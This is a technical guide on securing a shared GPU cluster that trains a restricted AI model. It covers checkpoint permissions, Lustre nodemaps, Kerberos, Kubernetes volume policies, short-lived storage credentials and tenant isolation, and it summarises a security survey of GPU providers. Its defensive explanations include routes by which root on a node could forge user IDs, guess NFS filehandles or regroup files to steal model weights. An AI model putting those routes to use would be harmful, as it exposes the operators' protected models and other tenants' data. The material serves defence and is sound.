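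Confidential computing protects a virtual machine from the node's administrators. The processor encrypts the machine's memory, the GPU blocks outside access to its own memory, and data travels between them encrypted. Zhu and colleagues measured the slowdown on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs in 2024. Most language-model queries slowed by less than 7%, and large models hardly slowed, because the overhead comes from transferring data rather than computing. They tested running models, not training across many nodes, which moves much more data. The encryption also doesn't restrict a user whose job runs inside the virtual machine.

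On the example cluster, Enroot with Pyxis is a sensible default for Slurm jobs. Kata is worth the extra work for AI agents and for evaluations that run code from outside, if they have to share nodes with other people's jobs.

### Sharing one GPU between jobs

Many small experiments don't need a whole GPU, so operators often let several jobs share one. With time-slicing, the jobs take turns. Each job has its own address space in GPU memory, but nothing limits how much memory it uses, and a fault in one job can crash the others. Only the driver keeps their data apart. Time-slicing is fine for one person's notebooks or for a team whose members are allowed to see each other's work.

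Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) instead can split one GPU's hardware into as many as seven parts, each with its own processing units and its own share of memory and cache. A job can't use another part's memory, and jobs in other parts have much less effect on its speed. Not every GPU supports MIG. In Graz, Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues can divide their H200 and RTX PRO 6000 cards but not their L40S cards.

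MIG doesn't protect against root or a driver flaw, because all the partitions on a node use the same driver. It is a good way to give students and small projects a predictable share of a GPU. The restricted model needs a whole node anyway, so there's little reason to let anyone else's job run beside it.

A job can also leak data to the next job on the same GPU. NVIDIA's driver normally clears memory before another process gets it, but operators can add a reset with `nvidia-smi --gpu-reset` after a job that used the restricted weights. The reset needs root and fails while any program, including a monitoring service, has the GPU open. In Slurm, the reset can run in the epilog. If the epilog exits with an error, Slurm takes the node out of service, so the next user doesn't get it in an unknown state.

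The node's ordinary memory and disks are more likely than GPU memory to hold useful leftover data. Programs leave files in `/tmp`, in the shared-memory directory `/dev/shm` and on local drives. These sometimes include a whole checkpoint that a job copied there for speed. Slurm has a plugin that gives each job private temporary directories and deletes them when the job ends. Files elsewhere on local drives need separate clean-up.

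### Operators without permanent root

None of the 15 operators needs to be root all the time. Configuration tools can install packages and change settings on every node from a reviewed repository, and Slurm's Operator level covers most work on queues and limits. But anyone who can approve changes to that repository or to the nodes' boot image can run code as root, so the repository should require a second person's approval.

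For the remaining work, an operator can request root on one node for a limited time. This `sudo` rule gives Eli root on `gpu012` until 18:00 UTC on 8 December and records what appears on the terminal:

```text
eli  gpu012=(root) NOTAFTER=20261208180000Z LOG_OUTPUT: ALL
```

A program should add such rules after someone approves the request, the way Graz handles membership changes. SSH certificates that expire after a few hours can replace permanent keys. In both cases, expiry prevents new sessions but doesn't end open ones, so something also has to close root sessions when their time is up.

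Root can delete any record on the node. `sudo` can send its recordings to another machine as they happen, and operators with root on GPU nodes should not have root on that machine. Recording only the output is usually enough, and recording keystrokes would also capture passwords.

A person who has root for ten minutes can install a program that preserves that access, or turn off session recording and read the model weights. Rebuilding the node from its image afterwards, as Andrew Martin recommends for emergency access, removes most such programs but doesn't undo firmware changes. If a recording stops early, a reviewer should ask why.

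### Patching nodes during a long training run

Most of the providers that Nanos and colleagues tested patch on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. They argue that this is too slow now that openly available AI models can help turn the public description of a flaw into a working attack. A site needs an automatic daily check of vendors' bulletins and a way to update nodes without cancelling everybody's jobs.

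On the example cluster, the 64 nodes in `general` should be secured first. Any of the 200 users can run code there, and the shared Slurm key lets anyone with root on one of those nodes reach the pretraining team's files.

Slurm can do most of the work:

```bash
scontrol reboot ASAP nextstate=RESUME reason="driver update" gpu[001-016]
```

Each of these 16 nodes stops accepting jobs, finishes the ones it has, reboots into the updated image and returns to service. Jobs in `general` can last two days, so updating all four groups takes at most about eight days, and 48 nodes stay available throughout. For a serious flaw, the operators can update all 64 nodes at once and finish in about two days, but a node's free GPUs sit idle until its last job ends.

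"Drain" means something different in Kubernetes than in Slurm. `kubectl drain` evicts running pods, so using it on a node in the middle of a training run can stop the whole run. `kubectl cordon` only prevents new pods from being scheduled on the node. Operators should cordon the node, wait for its jobs to finish and only then drain it.

Ana's run may last 30 days, which is too long to wait to update the nodes. If she trains on 60 nodes and leaves four spare, the operators can update the spares while the run continues. Whenever a hardware fault forces a restart from a checkpoint, they swap in the four updated nodes and then update the four they replaced. Covering all 60 takes 15 swaps, which is acceptable for a routine update.

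For an urgent fix, the operators should schedule one pause. Ana's program saves a checkpoint, all 64 nodes reboot together and the run resumes. A half-hour pause on 512 GPUs would lose 256 GPU-hours, probably less than 15 separate restarts would. The operators should first try the new image on a few nodes in `general`, because a driver that slows the run or breaks its networking could waste far more GPU time than the pause.

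## Storing checkpoints on a filesystem that many jobs share

After every reboot or hardware fault, Ana's run resumes from its latest checkpoint. A full checkpoint of the restricted model is seven times as large as the weights alone. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count 14 bytes per parameter for a common training setup:

| Contents | Bytes per parameter | For 400 billion parameters |
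|---|---|---|
| Weights used in the computation | 2 | 0.8 TB |
| Full-precision copy of the weights | 4 | 1.6 TB |
| Two running averages kept by the optimizer | 8 | 3.2 TB |
| Total | 14 | 5.6 TB |

Twenty retained checkpoints take up 112 TB.

*DataStates-LLM* (2026) notes that the optimizer's data makes up most of a checkpoint, but a thief needs only a copy of the weights to run the model. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), training software typically saves the weights as a single file, while each GPU writes its own piece of the optimizer's data. Those pieces usually contain a second, full-precision copy of the weights, so an operator who restricts access only to the weights file leaves a complete model exposed.

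A checkpoint can also contain many files. DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, can write hundreds per process, according to *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025). Even at 100 files for each of Ana's 512 GPUs, one checkpoint would have 51,200 files and twenty would have over a million. Nobody can check that many files' permissions by hand, so the default permissions have to be right.

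### Why copies multiply

Large training runs fail often. Han and colleagues cite a 54-day period of Llama 3 training at Meta with 419 unexpected interruptions, nearly eight a day. After each interruption, the run must repeat the work done since the last checkpoint, so teams save often and keep several checkpoints in case the newest is damaged.

To speed up recovery, several checkpointing systems also keep snapshots in memory, both on the node itself and on a neighbouring node. TierCheck keeps recent changes to the training state there and deletes them only after the matching full checkpoint has reached permanent storage.

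Ordinary work also creates copies of checkpoints. Evaluators need a copy of the weights without the optimizer state. Engineers convert the weights to other formats, often with fewer bits per parameter, which shrinks the model to 400 GB at 8 bits or about 200 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit version may lose some quality, but it is the easiest to steal. Ana might copy a checkpoint to her personal scratch directory to try a fix, and the backup system might then copy that directory too.

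Many sites also cache weights on each node's local drives, though whether this helps is worth measuring. In Graz, Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues found that loading 140 GB from a node's own drives took about 20 seconds, four times as long as from shared storage. They serve the weights from shared storage instead, which leaves fewer copies to track.

### How Linux decides who can open a file

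Every file has an owner, a group, and separate read, write and execute permissions for the owner, the group and everyone else. Administrators write these permissions as digits, so `0640` means that the owner can read and write, the group can read, and everyone else has no access. To open a file by its path, a user needs execute permission on every directory above it.

A program that creates a file usually asks for read and write permission for everyone. The user's umask, a setting that each process inherits, then removes some of those permissions. CS50's *umask* gives `022` as the typical default, which produces files with mode `0644`. Any cluster user who can reach such a file can read it.

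A new checkpoint file normally belongs to the user's primary group. If its directory has the set-group-ID bit, the file takes the directory's group. New subdirectories inherit the bit, according to GNU's documentation. This lets a team share files without running `chgrp` after every save.

Access control lists (ACLs) add permissions for other named users and groups. A directory can have a default ACL, which Linux copies to everything created inside. Linux then ignores the umask, according to *umask(2)* in the Linux manual pages. Operators can use a default ACL to protect checkpoints regardless of each researcher's umask, but an overly permissive one can expose the checkpoints of a researcher who set a restrictive umask.

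According to the Linux manual page *acl(5)*, the kernel checks the owner, then named users, then groups, then everyone else, and stops at the first category that matches. To keep the evaluators out, it is safer to give "others" no permissions and grant access only to the groups that need it. An operator could instead let others read and add an entry that gives the evaluators' group no permissions, but the manual calls this bad practice because a process can sometimes drop its group memberships by using a user namespace.

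### A directory layout for the restricted model

Suppose the example cluster uses Lustre, a filesystem that spreads data over many servers and is common on large machines. The operators could divide it like this:

```text
/lustre/m400/train       checkpoints from the training run
/lustre/m400/release     weights for evaluation, without optimizer data
/lustre/open/projects    other research
/lustre/open/scratch     personal working space
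```

These commands create the restricted half:

```bash
install -d -m 0711 /lustre/m400
install -d -o root -g weights -m 3770 /lustre/m400/train
install -d -o release -g weights -m 2750 /lustre/m400/release

setfacl -d -m u::rwx,g::r-x,o::--- /lustre/m400/train
setfacl -m g:evaluation:r-x /lustre/m400/release
setfacl -d -m u::rwx,g::r-x,g:evaluation:r-x,o::--- /lustre/m400/release
```

The group `weights` contains the 12 people on the official access list. The 3 in `3770` sets the set-group-ID bit and the sticky bit, and the sticky bit stops one researcher from deleting another's run directory. The `-d` option sets a default ACL. A service user called `release` copies finished weights into the second directory, so no researcher needs write access there.

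When Ana saves a checkpoint in `train`, its files get mode `0640` and the group `weights`, whatever her umask is. The evaluators can read `release` but not `train`. As long as their jobs read the weights under their own user IDs, the official access list should have 42 names.

Now suppose Ana sends the output of a short test run to `/lustre/open/scratch/ana`. The script that created her account gave this directory mode `0755` and no default ACL. Her umask is 022, so her program creates a checkpoint directory with mode `0755` and files with mode `0644`. All 200 users can read the restricted model, and since the run works normally, Ana has no reason to check the permissions.

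Creating personal directories with mode `0700` blocks other users from everything below them. This is a better fix than changing the umask to 027, which still lets the group read new files. At some sites every user has the same primary group, so the umask change may not help.

Moving a file with `mv` keeps its old ACL, so evaluators may be unable to read a checkpoint moved from scratch to `release`, and somebody in a hurry may then open it to everyone. Copying the file without the `-p` option lets the copy inherit the new directory's default ACL. `chmod` doesn't change a default ACL, so if `train` was open to everyone when an operator created its default ACL, new files may still be open after the operator closes the directory with `chmod`.

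This command lists anything in the two directories that gives permissions to "others", and it should print nothing:

```bash
find /lustre/m400/train /lustre/m400/release ! -type l -perm /007
```

### How the storage server identifies a user

File permissions only help if the server can identify the user making a request. By default, a node using the Network File System (NFS) sends a user ID and group IDs with each request. The server checks the file's permissions against these IDs but cannot verify them. Oracle's *NFS Authentication and Encryption Options* (2018) warns that anyone with root on a client can easily defeat this method.

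Root squashing doesn't solve this because it covers only user ID 0. The Linux manual page *exports(5)* cautions that it doesn't apply to any other ID, however sensitive.

Operators can easily tighten this a little. With the `manage-gids` setting, a Linux NFS server ignores the group IDs in the request and looks up the user's groups itself, and Lustre's metadata server can do the same. A pod that declares the ID of the `weights` group then gains no extra access, but one that declares Ana's user ID still gets Ana's access. The NFS export option `xprtsec=mtls` also requires each machine to present a certificate. This keeps out a laptop that someone plugs into the storage network, but it doesn't verify the user.

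Restricting access to a directory protects its files less over NFS than on a local disk. The server opens a file for any client that presents the file's filehandle, an identifier that clients normally get by looking up the path. *kNFSD Signed Filehandles* (Coddington, 2026) warns that clients can also guess filehandles and so bypass the permissions on the directories above the file. Coddington's patches let the server sign its filehandles. In the version committed to a kernel source tree, a server with the export option `sign_fh` rejects unsigned filehandles, as Coddington describes. Without this option, each file needs the right permissions of its own, even in a restricted directory.

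### Limiting what each node can mount

Root on a node in `general` can't read Ana's checkpoints if the storage servers block that node's access to the directory. In Lustre, operators can do this with nodemaps. A nodemap is a set of client nodes with its own rules on user IDs, root access and which part of the filesystem the nodes can mount. By default, Lustre identifies these nodes by network address.

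For the 64 nodes in `general`, the main commands would be:

```bash
lctl nodemap_add general
lctl nodemap_add_range --name general --range 10.10.1.[1-64]@o2ib
lctl nodemap_modify --name general --property trusted --value 1
lctl nodemap_fileset_add --name general --fileset /open
lctl nodemap_modify --name default --property deny_mount --value 1
```

`trusted` makes the servers accept user IDs unchanged. Root squashing is on unless someone sets the `admin` property. The fileset line restricts these nodes to `/open`, and the last line blocks any machine that isn't in a nodemap. The pretraining nodes, login nodes and storage servers therefore need their own nodemaps before an operator activates the rules with `lctl nodemap_activate 1`. The fileset appears as the top of the filesystem on a restricted node, so the `general` nodes should mount it at `/lustre/open` to keep paths the same across nodes.

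The servers have to enforce the restriction. A node can mount just a subdirectory, but AWS's *Mounting specific filesets* notes that nothing stops it from later mounting a different one or the whole filesystem.

Network addresses are weak evidence of identity. According to Buisson (2025), in *Changing nodemap membership paradigms*, operators can rely on them if users have no root on the nodes or if the site also uses strong authentication. Google Cloud's *IP-based access control* describes the address checks in its managed Lustre service as best effort and not a security guarantee. These rules are meant for the case where someone does become root, so the example cluster needs strong authentication.

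Lustre can authenticate nodes with Kerberos or shared secret keys. With shared keys, each nodemap has its own key, and the server refuses a node whose key doesn't match the nodemap for its address. Root on a `general` node can steal that node's key but can't use it to mount `/m400`. The key for the pretraining nodes must never be on a `general` node, not even in a disk image that both groups share.

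When nodemaps identify nodes by address, each node can belong to only one nodemap. The Lustre Collective's *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026* (2026) lists this among Lustre's remaining limits, along with the lack of strong tenant authentication. Buisson has been developing nodemaps that identify a client by its key alone, which would also let one node mount several tenants' directories with different keys. This work did not yet support Kerberos in the 2025 slides. *Managed Lustre* (Wang, 2026) presents another approach, which ties subdirectory mounts to identities in a cloud provider's access system.

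The main drawback is inconvenience. If the login nodes can access only `/open`, Ana has to submit a job to list her own checkpoints. The evaluators have a bigger problem because they work on `general` nodes, which can no longer mount `release`. The operators can put a few of those nodes in a third nodemap that includes `release`, or supply the weights through object storage.

### Kerberos, separate filesystems and encryption

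Kerberos is a login system in which a central server gives each user a ticket that expires. An NFS server that requires Kerberos treats a request as Ana's only if the node has her ticket. Root on a node she has never used can't impersonate her, but root on a node where her job is running can steal the ticket.

The main difficulty is that Kerberos tickets typically last about a day and Ana's run can last 30 days. Software has to renew her ticket and send it to every node in the job, and Kubernetes has nothing built in for this. Kerberos can also encrypt all traffic (`sec=krb5p`), but that can slow down storage that has to deliver tens of gigabytes per second.

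Lustre can use Kerberos to authenticate whole nodes. An old Lustre Wiki page describes a shortcut in which every node has the same key file, but warns that one compromised node then makes them all insecure. On the example cluster, the shortcut would let anyone with root on any of the 128 nodes impersonate a pretraining node.

Giving the restricted model its own filesystem, on its own servers, is simpler to understand. The Lustre Collective rates this highest for isolation but points out that it needs more infrastructure and makes tenants' capacity harder to change. That may be acceptable for one model with 112 TB of checkpoints, but it would be wasteful for 25 research projects.

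On NFS, each project should have its own filesystem on the server, such as a ZFS dataset. Exporting a separate directory for each project is simpler, but according to the exports manual, a malicious client may be able to reach files outside an exported subdirectory. The separate filesystems can share the same disks, so they don't waste much space.

Operators should test any of these arrangements from an ordinary job. Nanos and colleagues found that storage servers at some GPU providers didn't enforce volume access rules correctly, and that some customers could reach the provider's underlying storage network directly.

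Many storage systems encrypt their disks, which protects the data on stolen or discarded disks. Disk encryption doesn't protect the data from a job or from root on a node, because the server has the key and decrypts the data for any request it accepts.

With client-side encryption, the node encrypts the data and the servers store only the encrypted form. In Ceph, another distributed filesystem, the storage servers do not have the keys, according to Ceph's documentation. Lustre also offers client-side encryption. With the Linux version, fscrypt, only ordinary permissions separate users on a node while a key is loaded there, and root can read everything the key unlocks, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)*. Data stays protected if its key is absent throughout the attack.

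The operators could therefore load the key for `/m400/train` only on the pretraining nodes. An intruder on a `general` node who mounted the directory as Ana would not be able to read the files, but would still see their sizes, dates and permissions. The operators would have to copy existing checkpoints into a new encrypted directory, because fscrypt can encrypt only an empty one. The University of Tübingen tells users of encrypted folders on its cluster to expect a loss of up to 30% in speed, depending on the workload. It also says that it can't recover their data if they lose the password.

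| Protection | What root on a `general` node can still read | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Root squashing alone | Every user's files | Almost none |
| Kerberos for each user | Files of users whose tickets are on the node | Renewing tickets during long jobs |
| Nodemaps with separate keys | Everything in `/open` | Less convenient access to checkpoints |
| Separate filesystem | Everything on filesystems the node can mount | More servers, less flexible capacity |
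| Client-side encryption | Files whose keys are on the node | Speed and the care of keys |

Lustre Wiki's *Setting up Lustre Security* recommends combining nodemaps with shared keys or Kerberos, and adding encryption where data must stay secret from storage administrators. The example cluster should start with nodemaps and shared keys, because they protect the checkpoints from the nodes in `general` without requiring changes to Ana's training program.

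### Kubernetes volumes

Because any pod in `eval-restricted` can mount the volume claims there, the namespace should have a claim for `release` and none for `train`. An operator can create the volume by hand and reserve it:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: PersistentVolume
metadata:
  name: m400-release
spec:
  capacity:
    storage: 1Ti
  accessModes: ["ReadOnlyMany"]
  storageClassName: ""
  persistentVolumeReclaimPolicy: Retain
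  claimRef:
    namespace: eval-restricted
    name: m400-release
  csi:
    driver: lustre.example.com   # settings depend on the driver
    volumeHandle: m400-release
    readOnly: true
```

`claimRef` prevents a claim in any other namespace from taking the volume. The `readOnly` line is also necessary because the access mode `ReadOnlyMany` doesn't stop a pod from writing. Kubernetes mainly uses the access mode to match claims to volumes.

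The storage driver mounts the filesystem on the node and then makes one directory visible inside the container. The Lustre Collective notes that isolation with this method depends entirely on the security of Kubernetes and its containers. All pods on a node use the same nodemap, so a program that escapes its container can reach everything the node can mount. A volume can also start deep inside the directory tree. A pod that mounts `train/run7` never passes through `train`, so restrictive permissions on `train` don't protect the files in `run7`.

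Pods can sometimes mount shared storage without a claim. Kubernetes lets a pod's author write the address of an NFS server and a path directly in the pod's description. The Restricted Pod Security Standard blocks this, but Baseline doesn't. Some storage drivers accept similar direct requests, which even Restricted allows. An admission policy can limit pods to the types of volume they need:

```yaml
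validations:
- expression: >-
    object.spec.?volumes.orValue([]).all(v,
      has(v.persistentVolumeClaim) || has(v.emptyDir) ||
      has(v.configMap) || has(v.secret) ||
      has(v.projected) || has(v.downwardAPI))
  message: "Use a volume claim for shared storage."
```

The policy also blocks host directories, which jobs sometimes use as a cache for weights. Files in a host directory remain after the pod ends, and the next pod that mounts the directory can read them. An `emptyDir` volume is a better cache because Kubernetes deletes it when the pod leaves the node.

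A pod's group settings can change who has access to existing files. If a pod sets `fsGroup: 6000`, Kubernetes may change the group of every file in the volume to 6000 and let that group read and write the files. Kubernetes makes this change with the node's root privileges, so the pod's author doesn't need to own the files. On a shared volume, one evaluator's job could open a whole directory of checkpoints to the wrong group. The server may reject the change if it squashes root, but some sites turn squashing off for storage drivers.

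Whether Kubernetes attempts the change depends on the driver's settings. This command shows them:

```bash
kubectl get csidrivers -o custom-columns=\
NAME:.metadata.name,FSGROUP:.spec.fsGroupPolicy,MODES:.spec.volumeLifecycleModes
```

For shared checkpoints, the `FSGROUP` column should show `None`. `File` means Kubernetes applies the group to any volume. `Ephemeral` in the last column means pods can request volumes directly from the driver.

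Container images can also add groups, because Kubernetes by default combines the groups in the pod's description with those that the image's `/etc/group` file lists for its user. Someone could build an image that puts its user in a group with the same numeric ID as `weights`, and a policy that checks only the pod's description would miss it. If a site uses a policy to set numeric IDs, the policy should also set `supplementalGroupsPolicy: Strict`, which ignores the groups in the image.

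### Object storage and short-lived credentials

Object storage keeps each file as an object that programs fetch over the network by name. Amazon S3 is the best-known example, and many sites run compatible systems of their own. The server checks a signature on every request, so root on a node can't impersonate another user by changing a numeric user ID. An intruder can use only the credentials that are on the node.

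Those credentials are often permanent keys, which researchers paste into scripts and notebooks. A short-lived credential limits the damage from a leak. Under Kubernetes, a job can present a token for its service account, and the storage system returns a credential that expires after, say, an hour. The operators attach a policy that limits what the credential can do. This one lets the evaluators' jobs read one released version of the model:

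```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::m400-release/2026-12-01/*"
  }]
}
```

The job can't list, overwrite or delete objects, or read any other version. Some loading tools list a directory before they read it, so they need a list of file names instead. The policy applies to the service account `eval-runner`, so all 30 evaluators can get the credential by submitting a job.

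Slurm has no service accounts, and a token that a user obtains when submitting a job may expire while the job waits in the queue. A site can have the prolog fetch a credential just before the job starts. But if every node can request credentials for any user, anyone with root on one node can too, so the service that issues credentials should check with Slurm that the user has a job on the requesting node.

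Long jobs also need to renew their credentials. If Ana's program reads its credential only at the start, the first time it tries to save a checkpoint after the credential expires, the save will fail. She should test for this with a run that outlasts the credential before she starts one on 512 GPUs.

The choice between object storage and a shared filesystem involves more than security:

| | Shared filesystem | Object storage |
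|---|---|---|
| Speed | Very fast with the right network, and works with ordinary programs | Good with many parallel requests, but slower to start and may need a special loader |
| Control | Usually depends on the node to identify the user | The server checks a credential on each request |
| Logging | Often off, and may record a false user ID | Can record each read and the credential used |

A node takes at least 64 seconds to fetch the 800 GB of weights over a 100-gigabit connection, and longer if the storage servers can't keep up. That is more than twice as long as reading them from shared storage at the Graz speed, but the difference matters little for an evaluation that runs for hours. If the loading tool first downloads all the files to the node's local drive, someone has to delete that copy later. A loader that streams the weights straight into memory avoids making the extra copy.

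Lustre can record file opens in its changelogs, and operators can turn auditing on or off for each nodemap. These records contain the user ID that the node supplied, so an intruder posing as Ana appears in the log as Ana. Object storage logs identify the credential a program used more reliably, but operators may have to turn them on. Amazon, for example, doesn't record individual reads by default. If all evaluators use `eval-runner`, operators also need the Kubernetes audit log to find out who submitted the job.

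On the example cluster, Ana's run should write its checkpoints to Lustre, which can store 5.6 TB quickly and works with her existing software. The released weights are better kept in object storage, because the evaluators can then work on `general` nodes that have no access to `/m400`, and each read is logged.

### Deleting old checkpoints

Deleting the optimizer's data from older checkpoints saves a lot of space. If the team keeps three full checkpoints and only the 2-byte weights from the other 17, storage falls from 112 TB to about 30 TB. But someone could still steal a model from any of the 20 checkpoints, so the team also has to delete those that nobody needs.

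To do this safely, the operators need a register of copies. Each entry can be short:

```text
id:        m400-0412
location:  /lustre/m400/train/run7/step-50000
contents:  weights, full-precision copy, optimizer data
made from: original
owner:     ana
reason:    restart point
expires:   2027-01-15
```

The training program can add entries as it saves checkpoints, and the release and conversion tools can add entries for the copies they make. The "Made from" field lets operators trace all registered copies of a checkpoint if they find that it contains something it shouldn't. A copy without an expiry date should get a short one by default, perhaps 30 days, which its owner can extend by giving a reason.

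A scheduled program can then warn owners and delete expired checkpoint copies. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues run a similar check for expired projects in Graz, where archiving a project goes through the same approval queue as membership changes. Before deleting a checkpoint copy, the program should confirm that no running job depends on it.

Old copies of a checkpoint may remain after someone deletes it or restricts access to it. Filesystem snapshots keep old versions with their old permissions, so a checkpoint that was open to everyone last week may still be readable in a snapshot after Ana restricts access to the original. Object storage with versioning keeps earlier versions after a deletion, and backups can last for years. The operators should exclude checkpoint directories from general backups and give the few backups they need an expiry date in the register. If those backups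 are encrypted with a key used for nothing else, destroying every copy of the key makes them all unreadable.

The register won't include copies that people make by hand. This command lists directories in `/lustre/open` that contain more than 150 GB of larger files, a threshold low enough to catch a 4-bit copy of the restricted model:

```bash
find /lustre/open -type f -size +10M -printf '%s\t%u\t%h\n' |
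  awk -F'\t' '{s[$2 "\t" $3] += $1}
    END {for (k in s) if (s[k] > 1.5e11) printf "%.0f GB\t%s\n", s[k]/1e9, k}' |
  sort -rn
```

An operator has to run the search on an administrative node where root can read the whole filesystem. The 10 MB limit is low because a checkpoint split into 51,200 files has only about 109 MB per file. Many of the results will be datasets, but names ending in `.safetensors`, `.pt` or `.gguf` usually indicate a model. Comparing file hashes with those in the register identifies exact copies but misses converted or compressed ones. Someone deliberately hiding a copy can also split it across several directories.

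When the search finds an unregistered copy of the restricted model, the operators should restrict its permissions immediately but not delete it until they have recorded its owner, dates, old permissions and ACL. Those details help show who could have read the copy and for how long.

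## Deciding which teams may share nodes, networks and control planes

A tenant is a team, project or customer whose work the operators want to keep apart from other work on the same cluster. On the example cluster, storage rules already separate the tenants' files, but their jobs can still run on the same nodes, use the same network and depend on the same scheduler. Each further separation leaves GPUs idle, takes staff time, or does both.

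### Five levels of separation

| Level | A single failure that exposes another tenant | Idle GPUs | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared nodes, separate namespaces or Slurm accounts | A container escape or driver flaw on a shared node | Almost none | Least |
| Nodes reserved for one tenant | A stolen credential that works on other nodes, such as Slurm's key | Whatever the tenant isn't using | Some, for policies and for moving nodes |
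| A virtual control plane for each tenant, on shared nodes | A container escape, or administrator access to the underlying cluster | Almost none | One more control plane per tenant to upgrade |
| Virtual machines | A flaw in the hypervisor | Few if each job gets a new machine | Complex setup for GPUs and fast networks |
| A separate cluster | A stolen administrator login that works on both | Whatever the tenant isn't using | A second set of upgrades and monitoring |

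The order is approximate, because a virtual control plane protects Kubernetes objects better than reserved nodes do but doesn't prevent a container escape. Operators can also combine levels. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* describes isolation as a spectrum from "soft" to "hard", where hard usually means the tenants don't trust each other.

### Reserving nodes for one tenant

In Kubernetes, a taint on a node keeps pods away unless they declare a matching toleration. Anyone who writes a pod can declare one, so a taint by itself only prevents accidents. It is safer to label the nodes and have an admission policy require each namespace's pods to select the right label:

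```yaml
validations:
- expression: >-
    object.spec.?nodeSelector[?'node-restriction.kubernetes.io/pool'].orValue('')
    == 'general'
  message: "Pods in this namespace must select the general nodes."
```

The kubelet checks the selector again before it starts a pod, so a pod's author can't avoid the rule by naming a node directly. When Kubernetes' NodeRestriction plugin is on, a kubelet can't change labels with this label's prefix, so an intruder with root on a `general` node can't relabel the node to get the pretraining team's pods scheduled there.

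Someone who escapes a container on a node reserved for one tenant finds only that tenant's jobs there. However, the Kubernetes documentation warns that a skilled attacker could use the permissions of the kubelet, or of another pod on the node, to reach tenants on other nodes, so add-ons that run on every node still need narrow permissions.

Slurm can reserve nodes in several ways. Setting `ExclusiveUser=YES` on a partition lets jobs share a node only if they belong to the same user. Slurm's development documentation writes this as `Exclusive=USER`, so operators should check the manual for their version. SchedMD's *Multi-Category Security (MCS) Guide* describes a way to let jobs share nodes within one Slurm account:

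```ini
MCSPlugin=mcs/account
MCSParameters=enforced,select,privatedata
```

The drawback is that jobs can no longer preempt (push aside) jobs from another account, so operators can't fill a team's idle nodes with low-priority work and reclaim the nodes when the team needs them.

`OverSubscribe=EXCLUSIVE` gives every job in a partition whole nodes. `OverSubscribe=NO` only stops two jobs from using the same processors or GPUs, so jobs can still share a node. A SchedMD engineer explains the difference in the support ticket *Multiple jobs on a node despite Oversubscribe=EXCLUSIVE* (2020). The site in that ticket had seen several jobs on one node under `EXCLUSIVE`, before it switched to `NO`, so it is worth testing the setting by submitting two one-GPU jobs and checking whether they run on the same node.

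A reservation sets nodes aside for a limited time. This one gives the evaluators 20 nodes for three days:

```bash
scontrol create reservation ReservationName=eval-round NodeCnt=20 \
  PartitionName=general Accounts=eval \
  StartTime=2026-12-14T08:00 Duration=3-00:00:00
```

Slurm does not start a job on reserved nodes if the job would run past the reservation's start time. On Isambard-AI, Watson and colleagues used a reservation to keep users' Slurm jobs off a group of nodes, then installed Kubernetes on them.

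### A control plane for each team

Kubernetes teams with separate namespaces still share custom object types, storage classes and webhooks, so two projects that need different versions of the same add-on can conflict. A virtual control plane gives each team its own API server, controllers and database. A synchronising program copies the team's pods to the underlying cluster, which runs them on its nodes. The team can install what it likes, and mistakes in its policies don't affect other teams.

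vCluster, from the company of the same name, is one such product. Its guide says that tenants on shared nodes also share a kernel, and calls node sharing a cost model instead of a security boundary. In its stronger "private nodes" model, each tenant's nodes connect to that tenant's control plane through an encrypted tunnel, and each tenant has separate network and storage software.

vCluster says that operators of the underlying cluster can't inspect the workloads on private nodes through the Kubernetes API. But the tenant's control plane still runs on the underlying cluster, so an administrator there could take its credentials and use those instead. Private nodes protect tenants from each other better than from the operators.

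### Tests of 25 GPU providers

Nanos and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, looked for isolation failures at companies that rent out GPU clusters. From April to July 2026 they tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in detail. With customer-level access, they compared software versions with public security bulletins, checked the configuration, and used AI models to help demonstrate known flaws. They also interviewed providers and customers. They reported their findings to the providers, all of which either confirmed a fix or passed a retest within 90 days.

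One provider gave its customers vCluster control planes on shared nodes. Testers could see the names of other tenants' namespaces, node labels and hardware details. They then found software more than two years out of date, a network policy that didn't block traffic as intended, and a kubelet on every node with a public internet address. Together, these faults created three possible ways to run code as another tenant. The testers built one of them in an afternoon and used it on a second tenant that they controlled. Another company on the cluster served AI models to the public, so its customers' prompts were also at risk.

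Other providers had monitoring systems and InfiniBand networks that exposed tenants to each other. The survey is good evidence that these faults occur at commercial providers, but it can't show how common they are. It covers only providers that supplied a cluster for SemiAnalysis's ratings, which aren't a random sample, and it doesn't count how many had each fault. It also doesn't name the providers that failed, so outsiders can't check the findings. Many of the providers' customers had root on their nodes, unlike the researchers on the example cluster.

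The company behind vCluster replied in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) that the provider had deployed the product against its recommendations, which reserve shared nodes for internal use and call for private nodes when tenants are customers. Nanos and colleagues describe the documentation the same way. The provider fixed the problem mainly by upgrading vCluster and following that advice.

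Both companies have a commercial interest here. vCluster sells software for managing private nodes, and its *ClusterMAX™ Criteria Guide* shows that SemiAnalysis's rating criteria list vCluster as an example of adequate isolation. The technical point still holds, because a separate API server can't stop a program from attacking a kernel that two tenants share.

Choosing the wrong level of isolation early can take a lot of work to correct. According to vCluster, the cloud provider CoreWeave started with namespaces and vCluster on shared nodes, then needed years and a large team to build its own Kubernetes service that isolated customers properly.

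### Whether namespaces are enough among colleagues

Nanos and colleagues tell providers not to rely on namespaces to separate tenants on shared nodes. People who build these systems disagree about whether coworkers in the same organization also need stronger separation than namespaces provide.

Stakater's *kubernetes multi tenancy* argues that most platforms need only soft isolation and end up with hard isolation by accident, as their clusters multiply. With namespaces, operators run and upgrade only one control plane, and teams can use each other's spare GPUs. Stakater sells a tool for managing namespaces, but vCluster, which sells the alternative, also accepts shared nodes for internal teams. Its conditions are that everyone who runs workloads belongs to the organisation, the teams accept a shared kernel, no contract requires dedicated hardware, and operators enforce security settings before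 a team joins.

The argument against sharing nodes with colleagues is that a shared kernel exposes each user to every package and AI agent running under the others' accounts, and people can trust a colleague without trusting all of that software. vCluster also recommends private nodes for an internal team if the organisation's compliance staff treat that team as separate.

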